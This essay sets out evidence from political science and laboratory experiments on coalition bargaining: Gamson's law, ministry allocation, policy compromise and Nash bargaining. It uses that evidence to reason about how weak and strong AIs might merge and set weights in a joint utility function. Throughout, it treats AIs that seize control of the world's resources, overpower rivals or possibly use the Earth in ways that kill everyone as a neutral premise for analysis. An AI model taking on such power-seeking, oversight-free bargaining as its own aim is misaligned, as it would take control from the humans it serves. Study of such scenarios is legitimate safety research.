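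The small partner gets at least its proportional share everywhere in the table, while the middle partner gets less than its share outside postwar Western Europe. The small partner's bonus is about four points in postwar Western Europe but only about one in the other postwar democracies and the Indian states. An estimate of a weak AI's weight based on Western European cabinets may therefore be too high.

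A strong AI that already controlled most of the world's computing power would resemble a president in that its partners couldn't remove it. A weak AI would have little to bargain with if the strong AI didn't need it. Even if the strong AI needed it to complete the merger, the weak AI would afterwards be in a worse position than a party in a presidential cabinet, which can still trade its votes on each new law.

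Chaisty and Power also find that cabinets are more proportional where parties are well organised and have strong roots in society. Once they account for regional differences and the level of democracy, this holds only in parliamentary systems. Organisation seems to help a party defend its share when the formateur depends on parliament. Similarly, a weak AI that could act and negotiate reliably would gain little from that reliability if the stronger AI could do without it.

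### Parties that others do not want as partners

Bargaining weights are calculated as if every party were willing to work with every other, but in practice some parties are so unwelcome that their seats count for little. In Germany's 2025 parliament, a majority needs 316 seats. The CDU and CSU have 208 as one group, the Alternative for Germany (AfD) has 152, the SPD 120, the Greens 85 and the Left 64.

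The bargaining weights are 3 for the CDU and CSU together, 2 each for the AfD and the SPD, and 1 each for the Greens and the Left. Adding either the AfD or the SPD gives the same groups of parties a majority, and the AfD has 32 more seats. Neither seats nor bargaining weights would have predicted that the SPD would get seven ministries and the AfD none, which happened because the CDU had ruled out governing with the AfD.

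Refusing to govern with one party can also strengthen a more acceptable party, even one that is no stronger judged by seats alone. Without the AfD, the CDU and CSU could reach a majority only with the SPD or with both the Greens and the Left. If they also refused the Left, the SPD was their only possible partner.

Even when radical parties get into government, they seem to do worse than Gamson's law predicts. *Radical Weakness* (2025), by Timo Sprang, examines 555 coalitions in 33 OECD countries since the Second World War. According to a summary by poliscidata, a political science website, radical parties often hold fewer ministries than their size would justify, more because their bargaining position is weak than because they choose to give up ministries in return for policies.

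A party that most others reject is plausibly in a weak position because it has few other coalitions to join, so its partner can offer it less without fearing that it will leave. The radical parties that reach government are probably the ones that other parties find easiest to accept. If so, the penalty among governing parties understates how much being disliked hurts a party, since the least acceptable ones get no ministries at all.

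A party can be excluded from government even after another party has negotiated with it. In early 2025, Austria's far-right Freedom Party, which had won the most seats in the previous year's election, negotiated with the conservative People's Party for more than a month. According to The Loop's *Coalition bargaining failures lead to more productive cabinets*, the two agreed on many issues but not on some key policies or the division of ministries, and the talks collapsed. The People's Party then formed a government with the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS. The collapse also shows that dividing ministries can be part of the real bargaining rather than a formality that leaders settle afterward.

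Other AIs could dislike a weak AI for its goals or only for the resources it would use. A paperclip AI might be indifferent to human welfare and object only to the metal and energy spent on it. It would then have no more reason to exclude an AI that cared about humans than one that wanted thumbtacks, if both asked for the same resources. The penalty for radical parties would be a poor guide to that case.

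The comparison is closer if the goals conflict directly, for example if another AI wanted to use the Earth in a way that would kill everyone on it. That AI would then have to give up more than resources to give weight to human welfare, and it might prefer a different partner, even one with slightly less power. A weak AI that cared about human welfare could therefore have enough power to be pivotal and still be excluded, like the AfD. It would do better if no acceptable partner could take its place, because the others would then have to choose between including it and not merging.

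Some of the pressure to keep radical parties out of government has no clear counterpart among AIs. A party that governs with extremists may lose voters who object to them, and its own members may rebel. An AI with a single goal and no voters would care only about how the deal affected that goal. AIs could therefore be more willing than politicians to merge with a partner whose aims they opposed, if they needed its power.

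## Laboratory experiments on dividing a prize by votes

In real parliaments, a party with many seats can usually complete more majorities and is also more likely to lead the coalition talks, so it is hard to tell which advantage brings it ministries. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many votes each player has, who can make proposals and what happens if talks fail. Three players with 33 votes each have the same bargaining weights as three with 45, 45 and 9, because any two can form a majority in both games. If the players divide the money differently in the two games, the number of votes itself must affect the division.

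### Nine votes or 45

Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, made this comparison with students at Ohio State University. Groups of three divided $30 under Baron and Ferejohn's rules, and delay did not reduce the money. Each session had ten games, with new groups each time, and the experimenters paid students for one game chosen at random, plus $8 for taking part.

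In one version, 27 students had 33 votes each. In another, 24 students had 45, 45 or 9 votes, and each student's chance of proposing was proportional to their votes. In a third, 27 students had the same unequal votes but equal chances of proposing. Between 12 and 18 students from each version came back for a second session. The table shows how these returning students divided the money in the first two versions when a proposer and one partner took all of it. Fréchette and colleagues reported these figures later.

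| Proposer and partner | Gamson's law | Baron and Ferejohn | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 votes and 33 votes | 50–50 | 67–33 | 55–45 |
| 45 votes and 45 votes | 50–50 | 67–33 | 57–43 |
| 45 votes and 9 votes | 83–17 | 67–33 | 58–42 |
| 9 votes and 45 votes | 17–83 | 67–33 | 46–54 |

A proposer with 45 votes gave almost the same share to a partner with nine votes as to one with 45. The small partner's 42% is far more than the 17% that Gamson's law predicts, and well above the roughly 24% that Martin and Vanberg's average slope for real cabinets implies for a party of that relative size. The last row of the table rests on few cases, because students with nine votes rarely got to propose. When all three students had an equal chance to propose, small proposers kept 52%.

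The choice of partners also fits Baron and Ferejohn's model better than Gamson's theory. In Gamson's theory, a large player always chooses the small one, while Baron and Ferejohn's model implies a strong preference for the small player only when the chance of proposing depends on votes. When it did depend on votes, experienced large players offered money to the small player 77% of the time and to the other large player 47% of the time, sometimes to both. When the chances of proposing were equal, the figures were 61% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

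Proposers kept much less than the model's two-thirds, however, because students rejected about half of the offers of exactly a third of the money and nearly every lower offer. A proposer who offered a third would therefore keep 67% half the time and otherwise go to a new round, worth 33% to each player on average, for an expected share of about 50%. An offer of 45% was accepted almost every time and left the proposer with 55%, so proposers were earning close to the most they could.

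Students based their votes almost entirely on their own share. How much the proposer kept, or whether the third player got nothing, made little difference. The students seem to have had a minimum share they would accept, and it was higher than the minimum in the model.

In a fourth version, the money shrank by half each time a proposal failed, which the model predicts will raise the proposer's share from 67% to 83%. In the last three games, experienced proposers asked for 61%, compared with 55% when the money did not shrink, a much smaller increase than predicted.

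### Representatives who have to share

A student with 45 votes who takes 83% of the money gets five times as much as a partner with nine votes, who may see no good reason for the gap. But a party leader can justify a larger share by saying that the larger party has more people to reward. Fréchette and colleagues tested whether this difference explains why Gamson's law did so badly.

Groups of three students divided $50 by making demands in turn, roughly as in Morelli's model. In the first version, each student had one vote. In the second, two students had two votes each and the third had one. The third version kept these unequal votes, but students with two votes kept only half of what their side won, as if a colleague got the other half. Equal pay for each vote would then give the one-vote side 33% and a two-vote partner 67%, as Gamson's law predicts. The three versions had 36, 33 and 33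 new players respectively, and each version also had 15 experienced players.

| Version | Gamson's law | Morelli | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 50% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Unequal votes, large side keeps everything | 33% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Unequal votes, large side keeps half | 33% | 50% | 42% | 46% |

The percentages are the average shares that one-vote players got in two-party coalitions. Having to share helped the large players at first, but the small players learned to use their bargaining position. Over the last five games, none of the experienced small players accepted a share closer to Gamson's prediction than to an even split.

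Sharing had a bigger and more lasting effect in a five-player game. In *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (2005), Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli gave one student three votes and four others one vote each, the same bargaining weights as in the earlier parliament with one large party and four smaller ones. Under Baron and Ferejohn's rules, an experienced small player who proposed a coalition with the large one kept 52% of the $60. When the large player could take home only a third of its share, the small proposer kept 27%, close to its 25% of their combined votes.

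The model predicts 57% in both cases, so the change must come from what people consider an acceptable reward. These sessions had only three experienced large players each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but new players showed a similar drop, from 47% to 28%. A large party evidently has a stronger claim to a proportional share when it must divide that share among more people.

### Cabinet regressions on laboratory data

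Frechette and colleagues analyzed the first experiment with a regression like those that political scientists run on cabinets, comparing each player's share of the money with that player's share of the winning coalition's votes. If votes barely affect the bargain, the slope should be near zero. It was 0.37 for new players and 0.28 for experienced ones, so votes appeared to matter a good deal.

They then simulated 198 games in which every player followed Baron and Ferejohn's model exactly. The proposer always kept two-thirds of the prize, whether it had nine votes or 45, but the regression still gave a slope of 0.40 because players with more votes proposed more often and proposers kept more. In cabinet data, a link between seats and ministries could arise in the same way if large parties usually lead the talks.

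This can't explain all of Gamson's law. The slope for cabinets is about 0.80, twice as steep, and the points lie much closer to the line. Frechette and colleagues suggest that seats also approximate bargaining weight well when a parliament has many parties. But in Cutler and colleagues' data, seats predicted a governing party's share of ministries much better than bargaining weight did.

In the demand experiment, the result depended on how the regression measured votes. Fréchette and colleagues combined data from the equal-vote version and the version in which large players had to share. With the usual measure of votes, they found a slope of 0.58 and an intercept of 0.18, which is closer to Gamson's law than to an even split (a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.50). They then counted a partner's votes as zero whenever, under Gamson's theory, the proposer should have chosen someone who would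 take a smaller share. This lowered the slope to 0.16 and raised the intercept to 0.39.

They prefer the second measure because Gamson predicted who would govern as well as what each would get. But that measure tests both predictions at once, while political scientists who study cabinets usually make only the claim about shares. A party's failure to choose the partner that would take the smallest share is not evidence against that claim.

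The five-player experiment also tested whether the regressions used on cabinet data can distinguish the two bargaining models. Fréchette and colleagues ran these regressions on games played under each set of rules, and the results looked much like those for cabinets whichever rules the students had followed. The same regressions could distinguish the rules when simulated players behaved exactly as the theories say, but real people behaved much more alike under the two sets of rules than the theories predict. A formateur's bonus in cabinet data would therefore not show how the parties had bargained, even if researchers could agree on its size.

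### Choosing partners before dividing the prize

In these experiments, students with equal bargaining power divided money fairly evenly, while real parties divide ministries much more in proportion to seats. One reason may be that parties often agree on who will govern together before they divide the ministries. Kamm and Siegenthaler tested this explanation in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (2022) with 432 students at the University of Valencia.

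Each party had one vote per member. In the three-party game, five students formed two parties of two and one party of one. In the four-party game, seven students formed parties of three, two, one and one. In each party, a randomly chosen member bargained while the others watched, and the party then divided its winnings equally among its members. Each group bargained over 100 points. Students played ten times, each time in a new group, and earned €13.13 on average.

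The representatives could make and change offers at any time, but nobody could accept a division of the points during the first minute. There were three conditions, each with 144 students:

- In the baseline, representatives could form a coalition only by agreeing on how to divide the points.
- In the late-commitment condition, they could also commit to a coalition without agreeing on a division, but only after the first minute.
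- In the early-commitment condition, they could commit to a coalition from the start.

Once a majority had committed to a coalition, the other parties could no longer make or accept offers. All the coalition's members still had to agree on how to divide the prize.

Kamm and Siegenthaler compared the results with two predictions. In the proportional prediction, every person in the coalition gets the same amount. In the pivotal prediction, parties are rewarded for the majorities they can complete.

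| Coalition | Proportional | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Parties of one and two, in the three-party game | 33–67 | 50–50 |
| Parties of one and three, in the four-party game | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| Parties of one, one and two, in the four-party game | 25–25–50 | 33–33–33 |

When students could commit to a coalition before dividing the points, a third of the groups did so in the first game, and all of them did from the seventh game on. The table below gives the results over all ten games. Its last two rows come from a single regression of the proposer's share on both predictions.

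| Result | Baseline | Late commitment | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements that began with a coalition | Not possible | 24% | 88% |
| Median distance from proportional shares, in points | 9.0 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Median distance from pivotal shares, in points | 7.5 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Coefficient on the proportional share | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Coefficient on the pivotal share | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

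Early commitment brought the division very close to proportional. In the baseline and late-commitment conditions, the divisions were about equally far from the proportional and pivotal-power predictions, and the small differences between those distances could easily be due to chance. Students seem to have compromised between the two when they had to choose partners and divide the points together, so Kamm and Siegenthaler's claim that pivotal power "dictates outcomes otherwise" is too strong.

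Kamm and Siegenthaler's explanation is that, after a binding commitment, the small party can no longer switch partners to get a better offer, so a large party can hold out for equal pay per person without risking exclusion. Groups that committed to a coalition took about 125 seconds to reach an agreement, compared with 85 seconds for those that didn't. With commitment, the advantage of making the successful proposal shrank from 5.7 points to 1.7.

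Small parties accepted proportional shares because waiting was risky. In the three-party game, the pivotal prediction gives a small party half of the points if it gets into the coalition, but it has only a two-thirds chance of getting in, so it expects 33 points. Proportional division in an early coalition gives it 33 points for certain. In the four-party game, proportional division gives it a certain 25 points instead of a one-in-two chance of 33.

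The students' choices fit this account. Small parties that joined an early coalition got 7.6 points more than the average for all small parties that bargained later, including those that got nothing. Small parties that succeeded in the later bargaining got 12.5 points more than that average. The gain from joining early is somewhat overstated because it leaves out small parties that an early coalition had already excluded.

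Students rarely committed to a coalition when they could do so only after the first minute. By then, a suggestion to join up and settle the division later competed with definite offers of points. So it mattered when students could commit, as well as whether they could.

Kamm and Siegenthaler point out that their early-commitment coefficients resemble Warwick and Druckman's for Western European cabinets, which are 0.63 to 0.71 for seats and 0.14 to 0.26 for bargaining weight. This supports their explanation of Gamson's law but doesn't establish it, because other processes could produce similar coefficients. Real coalition talks can collapse after the parties have chosen partners, as Austria's did in early 2025, whereas the software in Valencia made every commitment final.

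### Students, small stakes and fairness

The students were bargaining over a few dollars or euros with strangers they might never deal with again. A party leader's career may depend on the result, and the leader may need today's partner again after the next election. Larger sums would not necessarily change behavior much. People also refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses, and Frechette and colleagues note that they still do so when the stakes are much higher.

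Fairness matters more for a comparison with AIs. AIs that cared only about their expected shares would accept the one-third that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts. They would reach the students' 55–45 split only if they also refused low offers, perhaps because they had committed to doing so to get better ones.

People may also divide things evenly because the alternatives are hard to calculate. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining (2025)* points out that even fairly simple bargaining rules make it difficult to work out which players are weak. A proposer who can't tell which partner would accept the smallest share is less able to exploit that partner. AIs that are better at this calculation might be less generous, even if they learned the same ideas about fairness from people.

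No published experiment seems to have tested language models with unequal votes. The closest, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining (2026)*, gives each of its three representatives one vote.

### Merging AIs and the order of agreement

Suppose three AIs have 40%, 40% and 20% of the power, and any two of them could merge and overpower the third. This matches the three-party game in Valencia. If they bargained over partners and weights at the same time, the weak AI could make the strong ones compete for it and might get a weight of up to 0.5, but it might also be left out. If it first made a binding commitment to merge with one of them, the experiment suggests that its weight would be closer to 0.33, its share of the pair's power.

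That second figure depends on more than timing, because early commitment removes the rival offers but doesn't determine how the two remaining parties divide the prize. In the experiment, a 33–67 split gave each of three people the same amount, and the students evidently found that fair. Two AIs might have no individual people to divide the prize among, and no reason to think each unit of computing power deserves an equal share.

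Without that norm, the division would depend on what each AI got if they failed to agree. In the experiment, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. A standard solution to two-sided bargaining, due to John Nash, is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For two AIs that valued their shares in the same simple way and would otherwise get nothing, this is an even split, however unequal their power. If each could fall back on resources in proportion to its power, the stronger one would have a better claim to a larger weight.

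A weak AI would also have to keep its veto until the weights were fixed, as the representatives in Valencia did after committing to a coalition. If it handed over its resources first, its partner could set the weights alone.

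## Whether a share of ministries becomes a share of policy

Students in the experiments received their share in cash, but a party that wins 18% of the ministries receives only offices. A weak AI would care about what happened to its goals, so cabinet data are useful evidence only if ministries bring a party the policies it wants. Political scientists disagree about how much they do. After Germany's 2017 election, the CDU agreed to give the finance ministry to the SPD, and the press called this a painful concession. The CDU's leader, Angela Merkel, replied that her party had also approved the agreed policies and that "the finance minister cannot simply do as he likes" (Bäck, Müller and colleagues, 2022, *Ministerial Autonomy, Parliamentary Scrutiny and Government Reform Output in Parliamentary Democracies*).

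### Ministerial control or compromise

Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle argued in a 1996 book that ministers largely control policy in their own fields. Drafting a law takes specialist staff and information, which only the responsible ministry has. Other ministers are too busy with their own departments to "poke their noses very deeply into the jurisdictions of their cabinet colleagues". If so, a coalition's policy is a collection of separate policies, each close to what the party holding that ministry wants.

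The rival view is that the partners settle every issue between them, whichever party holds the ministry. Martin and Vanberg (2014), in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, write the result as a weighted average:

compromise = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p is a party's position on the issue and w is its weight, or influence. The weights add up to 1. Martin and Vanberg base them on seat shares and adjust them for how much each party cares about the issue. If two coalition partners care equally, the one with 10% of their combined seats moves policy a tenth of the way from its partner's position to its own.

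Compromise can leave both parties better off than letting each set policy in its own ministries, a point Bäck and colleagues credit to Michael Thies. Suppose two equally strong parties disagree on economic and social policy. On a ten-point scale, party A wants both at 0 and party B wants both at 10. A holds the economics ministry and B holds social affairs. Each party's loss on an issue is the square of the distance between the policy and that party's ideal, so each further step away hurts more than the one before.

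| Outcome | Economic policy | Social policy | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each minister decides alone | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both compromise | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Only B compromises | 0 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Only A compromises | 5 | 10 | 125 | 25 |

Both parties prefer the compromise to separate control, but each would do best by keeping control of its own field while the other compromised. Ministers can try this by claiming that the agreed policy has turned out to be unworkable, and their partners may lack the expertise to check.

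The advantage of compromise disappears if each step away from a party's ideal adds the same loss, because each party then loses 10 under either arrangement. It can also disappear if the parties have different priorities. Suppose A cares nine times as much about the economy as about social policy and B has the opposite priorities, with each party's total concern unchanged. Each party then loses 20 under separate control, but still loses 50 if they meet halfway on both issues. A compromise does better than separate control only if it takes these priorities into account. For example, each party loses 18 if economic policy is set at 1 and social policy at 9.

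### What happens to ministers' bills and reforms

Martin and Vanberg tested which view fits real coalitions by comparing 1,109 government bills from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, dating from roughly 1982 to 2002, with the versions that emerged from parliament. They assumed that each bill began at the position of the minister's party, because ministers use new bills to show supporters what they stand for. If coalition partners enforce a compromise, parliament should change a bill more when the minister's party is further from that compromise. If ministers control policy, the amount of change should not depend on their disagreements with other parties.

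Parliament changed about 30% of the articles in a typical bill. Martin and Vanberg used experts' placements of the parties on 20-point policy scales to measure how far each minister's party was from the compromise. For a bill of 24 articles, increasing that distance from almost nothing to four points raised the expected number of changed articles from 5.4 to 8.1. The minister's distance from the party in the middle of parliament, which decides policy according to some theories, had no clear effect once they accounted for the compromise.

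This is good evidence that partners interfere with each other's bills, but weaker evidence that the final laws match the compromise. Martin and Vanberg counted changed articles and did not measure what the changes did. On about 60% of the bills, the minister's party was within one point of the compromise, so there was little to correct. They chose these three parliaments because the committees there can investigate and rewrite bills.

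In *Coalition Government, Legislative Institutions, and Public Policy in Parliamentary Democracies* (2020), Martin and Vanberg argue that each view holds under different parliamentary rules. An early version of the article studies changes in the generosity of unemployment benefits in 15 European democracies over about 40 years. Benefits followed the position of the party that held the ministry where parliaments had weak powers to check ministers. Where those powers were strong, benefits followed the coalition's compromise, and the minister's party had no more influence than its partners. The test measures policy as written into law, but it covers only one field, and countries with strong parliaments may also differ from the others in other ways.

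Bäck and colleagues covered more policy fields, collecting over 2,000 social and economic reforms from nine Western European countries between about 1985 and 2005. They reasoned that a new minister has more to change if the ministry previously belonged to a party with very different views. Cabinets made an average of 12.7 reforms per policy area. In the weakest parliaments, each extra point of distance between the old and new ministers' parties was associated with about nine more reforms. In the strongest parliaments, the distance made practically no difference.

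The number of reforms depended less on how far the coalition's joint position had moved since the last government in strong parliaments than in weaker ones. It should have depended more if the partners had used strong parliaments to push through their joint programme. Bäck and colleagues infer that ministers who expect strict scrutiny shelve contested reforms, and that their partners can't easily revive them. This inference is indirect, since nobody recorded the reforms that ministers held back. The estimate for the weakest parliaments is also based on few cabinets, because at least three-quarters of the observations come from parliaments in the upper half of the scale.

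If the inference is right, holding a ministry where parliament is strong gives a party more power to block change than to make it. That could still help a junior party a great deal if it mainly wants to stop something, such as cuts to farm subsidies.

A ministry doesn't always have sole responsibility for a policy field, either. Klüser and Breunig (2023), in *Ministerial policy dominance in parliamentary democracies*, find that ministers dominate some fields much more than others. In a dissertation on Denmark, Klüser describes governments that gave several ministries responsibility for the same field to contain disagreements between coalition partners.

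A small party may find it harder than a large party to enforce a compromise. A party can watch a partner's minister by placing its own junior minister in the same department. Small parties get few junior ministers, and Martin and Vanberg report that these parties place them in the ministries where they disagree most with their partners. If a small party is promised a little influence on every issue, it will therefore find it hard to check on its own that the promise is kept, although a strong parliamentary committee can help.

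### Bargaining before an audience

Cutler and colleagues suggested that parties divide ministries in proportion to seats because their leaders are busy bargaining over policy. Martin and Vanberg (2020) give another reason in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*: the parties' supporters are watching. Most voters know roughly how big their party is and how many ministries it got, and a 2017 study by Nick Lin and colleagues found that they expect the shares to match. Few voters, however, can judge whether a complicated policy deal was good.

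In their model, two parties divide a simple good, such as the number of ministries, and a complex good, such as policy concessions. A party loses many supporters if its share of the simple good falls below what they expect. Suppose one party has 52% of the seats but enough bargaining power to get 64% of both goods. Its partner would then get 36% of the ministries, which would anger supporters who expected 48%, its share of the seats. The weaker party therefore gains by making policy concessions in exchange for another 12 points of ministries. The stronger party is willing to make this trade because its own supporters expect only 52%. The ministries end up proportional to seats, and the stronger party benefits from its extra bargaining power through policy concessions.

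The Dutch government of 2012 to 2017 was a coalition of the centre-right VVD and the Labour Party (PvdA). Each party got seven of the 14 ministries, though their estimated bargaining power would have given the VVD nine and the PvdA five. The economy was the most important issue for both parties, and they disagreed sharply about it. The VVD took five of the ministries that dealt with the economy, including the premiership and economic affairs, while the PvdA got three, including finance.

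There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 ministries equally between two parties. Martin and Vanberg compared them using a measure they call policy risk. A party's policy risk is higher when its partners control ministries in fields that matter a lot to it and where it disagrees with them. The actual division was among the best 20% for the VVD and among the worst 15% for the PvdA.

They then tested the pattern on the same 308 governments they used to study Gamson's law. They estimated each party's bargaining power from its chances of joining a different government, and compared it with the party's share of the ministries. Parties that got fewer ministries than their power implied faced less policy risk for each ministry their partners held. In one comparison, two parties each hold about half of the ministries, but one's bargaining power is 31 points above its share and the other's is 31 points below.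 The weaker party's predicted policy risk is more than 50% higher.

A moderate party could have both high bargaining power and low policy risk even if nobody had compensated it, because it has many possible partners and few serious disagreements. But Martin and Vanberg control for each party's distance from the coalition's average position, and they get similar results with a measure of power that ignores policy. It is therefore fairly likely that strong parties get better terms when ministries are allocated.

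The evidence that voters are the reason is much weaker. Martin and Vanberg claim only "initial support" for the theory, and they did not test whether supporters punish a party for getting too few ministries or whether party leaders worry that they will. They argue that a norm of fairness would not explain why strong parties get compensation. But a convention that covered only the number of ministries would produce the same pattern even if no voters were watching, because strong parties would still be free to use their power on everything else.

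Martin and Vanberg's earlier study of bills also doesn't fit the theory well. If policy concessions make up for dividing ministries in proportion to seats, policy should reflect bargaining power more than seats. Yet they found that a compromise weighted by seats predicted changes to bills better than one weighted by the majorities each party could complete. This is a reason for caution, though the two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure power differently and look at different stages of government.

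If the audience theory is correct, Gamson's law is a poor guide to a weak party's share of the whole bargain. Merging AIs would have no voters, and if they could inspect the full terms, they would have little reason to protect one visible share. The terms would instead depend on bargaining power. The earlier estimate of 0.09 for an AI with 5% of the power would be too low if the others needed it badly and too high if they could easily replace it. An AI might behave more like a party if it answered to people who checked only one simple figure, such as its share of computing power.

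### A domain or a little influence everywhere

The two views of coalition policy correspond to two deals that a strong AI could offer a weak one. The strong AI could hand over a domain, such as a planet, and let the weak AI's goals decide everything there, or it could give those goals a small weight in every decision. The two deals can differ greatly in value even when they look equally generous.

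Suppose a Green party has 10% of the seats in a two-party coalition with ten ministries. In each ministry's field, policy can lie anywhere between 0, the large partner's ideal, and 1, the Greens' ideal. The environment makes up 55% of what the Greens care about, and each of the other nine fields makes up 5%. If they control the environment ministry completely and get nothing elsewhere, the deal is worth 0.55 to them, on a scale where getting their way on everything is worth 1. If policy instead moves a tenth of the way towards their ideal in every field, and each step within a field is worth the same to them, they get only 0.10.

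If the large partner cares equally about all ten fields and loses the same amount with each step it concedes, it loses a tenth of what it could have had under either deal. The Greens gain more than five times as much from the environment ministry as from the other deal, because the ministry gives them influence where they want it most. If the partner instead gives them full control of a different ministry, they gain only 0.05.

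With Martin and Vanberg's adjustment for how much each party cares about each issue, environmental policy moves 38% of the way to the Greens' ideal and other policies move about 5%. This gives the Greens a value of 0.23, more than twice what they get from equal movement in every field but less than half the value of controlling the ministry.

The comparison changes if the first part of a policy's movement matters most. For example, the value of a policy in each field might rise with the square root of the distance it moves, so that moving a tenth of the way brings 32% of the possible benefit. The table also includes a party that cares equally about all ten fields.

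| What the junior party wants | Full control of its preferred ministry | A tenth of the way in every field |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the environment, every step worth the same | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Mostly the environment, first steps worth most | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| All fields equally, every step worth the same | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All fields equally, first steps worth most | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A party with one main concern should therefore ask for the ministry, and a party with many concerns that are easy to satisfy should ask for influence everywhere. Real junior parties often follow the first strategy. Martin and Vanberg cite a finding from Bäck, Debus and Dumont's *Who Gets What in Coalition Governments?* (2011) that parties focused on a few issues typically get the ministry they care about most. The ministry's value still depends on how much control comes with it. If the partner could amend Green bills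 until environmental policy was only halfway to the Greens' ideal, the ministry would be worth 0.28.

A weak AI that cared only about people now living on Earth would resemble the Greens, who have one main concern. Control of the Earth could give it most of what it wanted, and a paperclip AI would lose very little of the universe's metal. If the weak AI cared about people wherever they might live, or about preventing suffering anywhere, controlling a domain such as the Earth would protect only a small part of what mattered to it.

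Controlling a domain also doesn't protect it from decisions made elsewhere. An environment minister can't keep a river clean if the agriculture ministry permits the fertiliser that pollutes it. Similarly, a strong AI that left the Earth alone but surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave the planet dark. The weak AI would need rules about the strong AI's behaviour as well as a domain, or some weight in the strong AI's decisions.

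Influence over every area of policy would cover such cases, but a merged AI that gave human welfare a weight of 0.10 might make large concessions where they barely set back its other goals and none where they set those goals back a lot. It might use the Earth for paperclips if that weight was too small to outweigh the gain in paperclips.

The deals also differ in how the weak AI could enforce them. In a coalition, compromise is fragile because separate ministers carry it out and each can gain by cheating. Dai's merger removes that problem if the successor really has the agreed goal, since no separate party remains with its own field to protect. Giving the weak AI a domain is closer to the treaty in Alexander's story, in which both AIs continue to exist. The stronger AI could later take the domain back, unless the weak one could defend it or the two had built a system to protect it.

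## How a merged AI's weights would be set and what a weight buys

A weak AI that accepts a little influence over every decision, instead of a domain of its own, receives a weight in the merged utility function. For any number of AIs, the weighted sum that Dai proposed for two becomes

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

None of the weights is negative, and together they still add up to 1.

The main argument for this form is that AIs that bargained well would choose a Pareto optimal deal, one in which no party could do better without another doing worse. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to prove that a machine's policy is Pareto optimal for its two owners exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the value each owner expects from it. The proof does not determine the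 weights, so a merger can be Pareto optimal whether it gives a weak AI almost nothing or almost everything.

Weights also mean little unless the AIs' utilities share a scale. If an AI doubled every number in its utility function, its preferences would stay the same but its weight would count for twice as much. The examples below therefore give every AI the same range, from 0 for losing everything to 1 (or 100) for getting everything it wants.

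### Power shares and the Nash bargaining solution

The simplest rule sets each AI's weight equal to its share of power, as in Alexander's story. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that power inevitably shapes any compromise between rival value systems. He measures a side's power by its chance of winning if the sides fought for everything, and he expects that chance to depend roughly on the side's resources and potential for growth.

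One of Tomasik's examples shows why a power share can be the wrong weight, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and both are racing to control the first AI powerful enough to decide the matter. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so without a deal the ecologists expect 80 and the welfarists 20. A compromise can give both sides more, because the welfarists could concentrate on the animals that the ecologists care about least. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that if the welfarists get a value of A, the ecologists can still get 100 − A²/100.

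In symbols, the Nash bargaining solution described earlier maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what a side gets from the deal, and d is its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. The table compares this solution with a weight equal to power. The weights follow from Tomasik's curve, although he does not calculate them.

| Outcome | Welfarists' weight | Value to welfarists | Value to ecologists |
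|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | None | 20 | 80 |
| Weight equal to power share | 0.20 | 12.5 | 98.4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.40 | 33.3 | 88.9 |

With a weight of 0.20, the successor makes a concession to the welfarists only if they gain at least four times as much as the ecologists lose. Few concessions pass that test, so the welfarists end up with less than they would expect from fighting. They need a weight of at least 0.29 to prefer the merger, and the Nash solution gives them twice their power share. These numbers depend on the curve, but there is no general reason for a side's weight to match its power share, because the share describes what the side could get on its own and the weight describes how the successor makes trade-offs.

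Leverage also affects a party's share of the resources. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, and a design for staples that can hold paperclips inside them. The staple maximiser could offer to use that design in return for more than the one-third share that its power alone would justify.

A second worked example gives a result much closer to proportional. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Each country's utility is the logarithm of the resources it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

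The second and third columns below follow from this model, and the last applies the Nash solution to it.

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the stronger side would concede | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.025% | 60% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.016% | 37% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 0.011% | 8.8% | 1.5% |

The last column looks rather like Gamson's law with a small-party bonus, although the calculation involves no seats, voters or ideas of fairness. If the prize were larger compared with the loser's one unit, the Nash solution would be even closer to exact proportion. AIs might therefore have a reason to divide resources by power even if they aren't similar to political parties.

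That reason is fragile, however. A side with a 5% chance of winning would rather take any share above 0.016% than fight, and its opponent would concede up to 37% to avoid a fight. Real bargainers could settle anywhere in that range. The Nash solution is 6.2% because that split satisfies conditions that theorists find reasonable. Tomasik also points out that theorists have proposed at least three solutions for bargaining among more than two parties, and these can give different divisions.

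### Threats

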